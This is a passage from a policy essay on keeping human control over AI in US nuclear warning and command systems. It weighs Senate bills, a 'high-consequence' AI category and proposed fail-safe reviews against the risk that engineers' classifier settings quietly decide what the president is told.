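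By contrast, the Senate committee's rules for military AI in general, set out in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would require the Pentagon to design AI systems so that "commanders and operators" can exercise ultimate responsibility over the use of force. That is sensible in a conventional war, where civilians expect officers to make most decisions about individual strikes. In a nuclear war, the same arrangement would be delegative control.

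### Whether the rules reach the configurers

These rules arguably forbid mainly delegation to machines and do little about delegation to the people who configure them. Engineers could choose setting A or B for the classifier without telling the president and still comply with the posture review, section 1638 and the Senate committee's ban, as long as an officer read the alerts and the president made the decision. The posture review comes closest to covering the choice of setting, because the alerts inform the president. But the officer in the loop sees only what the classifier flags using a threshold someone else chose.

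The objection is therefore right about the nuclear provisions but less convincing about the committee's general rules. Those rules would hold personnel responsible for the development of AI systems as well as their use, and would require the Pentagon to test each system routinely throughout its life. The stricter of two categories would include any AI whose failure would severely affect the department's ability to carry out the system's mission, and missile-warning software would surely qualify. Liang adds that the Pentagon would have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection and collect reports of failures and near misses.

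Such records could help an investigator find out who chose a setting. They would not give the president that choice, because the tests mostly check whether a system works as designed, and both A and B could pass. The committee also wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. According to Liang, the testing office that would check the systems faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

Configuring a weapon can easily pass for human control, as the summary of Slotkin's bill shows. For conventional autonomous weapons, the bill is supposed to ensure that humans set "the left and right parameters" for the use of lethal force. By that standard, whoever configures the weapon supplies the human involvement. Surikov's automatic trigger would have met the standard, since he and his staff set its parameters. Slotkin's separate nuclear ban would rule out such a trigger, but a government that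 had promised only "human control" could argue that its engineers provided that control.

Gillibrand's bill covers much more of warning and advice. The text from Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026) defines "high-consequence" AI as uses that the secretary of defense designates as presenting heightened risk, including any use relating to nuclear command, control and communications. It also includes decision support in time-sensitive operations, a description that fits a president with six minutes to decide. The definition leaves unclear whether these uses count automatically or only after the secretary designates them. If designation is required, the secretary could leave the warning software out by not designating it.

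Such uses already exist. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball quotes the current head of STRATCOM as saying in March that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission, where they help to analyze and interpret vast streams of data. The quotation is considerably stronger evidence of AI in STRATCOM's work than a list of modernization plans, but it doesn't establish that a learned model is in the live warning chain, since STRATCOM analyzes data for many purposes. A ban on machines deciding to launch would still allow all of that analysis.

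### Making human control operational

Kimball worries that the speed of AI will weaken human oversight of war plans as well as decisions. Civilians already leave most of the detail to military staffs, and if AI let planners produce ten times as many options, civilians would have ten times as much to read.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Isabelle Williams, September 2026) goes further, arguing that keeping a human in the loop is important but insufficient. Williams finds it unclear what meaningful control would be if leaders depended on AI assessments, or needed AI to keep pace with events it had sped up.

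Williams proposes that every nuclear-armed state carry out "fail-safe reviews" that take AI into account. These are independent, periodic and comprehensive examinations of how well nuclear and related systems guard against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. Earlier reviewers may have assumed that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. Williams thinks reviewers can no longer assume any of this. She also wants governments to understand where AI is used outside the command system, in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting.

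A fail-safe review would be good at finding people who have the ability to use nuclear weapons but whose leaders don't know they have it. Independent reviewers who read the Minuteman manuals in 1973 could have told the defense secretary that the locks didn't make crews wait for a code from higher command. A review might also find that a threshold chosen by an engineer determined what the president heard. The reviewers would then have to ask who chose each setting and whether any leader had approved it, which are separate questions from whether the equipment is safe.

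Pre-delegation could escape such a review, since a launch under a valid standing permission is neither accidental nor unauthorized. A reviewer could report no fault after confirming that the permission was genuine, the general's codes were secure and the radios worked.

The proposals differ in what they would bring to light:

| Proposal | Delegation to a machine | Delegation to configurers | Delegation to officers |
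|---|---|---|---|
| **Senate committee's testing, records and incident reports** | Yes, if the system misbehaves in tests or in use | Partly, through the records | No |
| **Gillibrand's high-consequence category** | Yes, by identifying where AI is in use | Only if officials also examine the settings | No |
| **Fail-safe reviews** | Yes | Yes, if reviewers ask who chose the settings | Unauthorized ability, but probably not a standing permission |

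In peacetime, incident reports on nuclear warning systems can reveal false alarms but not a tendency to miss attacks. Setting A would produce a long record of false alarms, and someone would eventually ask why. Setting B would miss more attacks, but its record would look excellent because there would be no attacks to miss. A person would have to examine the setting itself to see the risk before a war.

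Fail-safe reviews have practical problems too. Like a leader's approval of the settings, a review would have to lapse whenever a supplier changed the model. Reviewers would also be hard to find. Williams observes that developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of expert, and military commands would have to show some of their most closely guarded secrets to people outside the nuclear field.

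### The case for a broad principle

The term "human control" is useful partly because it is vague. Biden and Xi could agree on one sentence even though their countries store, lock and command their weapons very differently. They would have had much more trouble agreeing that only a head of government may order nuclear use. The United States might have had to disclose whether its commanders still have any advance permission to use nuclear weapons, and Britain could not have signed without explaining its letters of last resort.

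A precise rule could also be dangerous. If a country convincingly promised that only its leader could order retaliation, its enemies would know that killing the leader could prevent it. The broad principle avoids this danger while still ruling out a machine like Surikov's trigger. It would also embarrass a leader who wanted to frighten an opponent with an automatic launcher, because making the threat would mean admitting that he was breaking his promise.

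Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that the principle of human control is not enough, and that security agreements between states must turn it into operational safeguards. Compliance with such agreements would be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but to learn whether software advises an officer or effectively decides for him, they would need to see the software, the procedures and the training. A software update could then change the answer overnight. No nuclear state is likely to grant a rival that access. Detailed safeguards therefore have a better chance at home, where legislators can demand them and reviewers with security clearances can examine the real system.

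States could still do more together than repeat the principle. They could tell each other that they had completed a fail-safe review without revealing its findings. They could also agree on what "human control" means, since SIPRI found little clarity about the key terms. Without having to disclose who holds the codes, they might start by deciding whether someone who only confirms a machine's recommendation, and has no time or independent information to question it, is in control.
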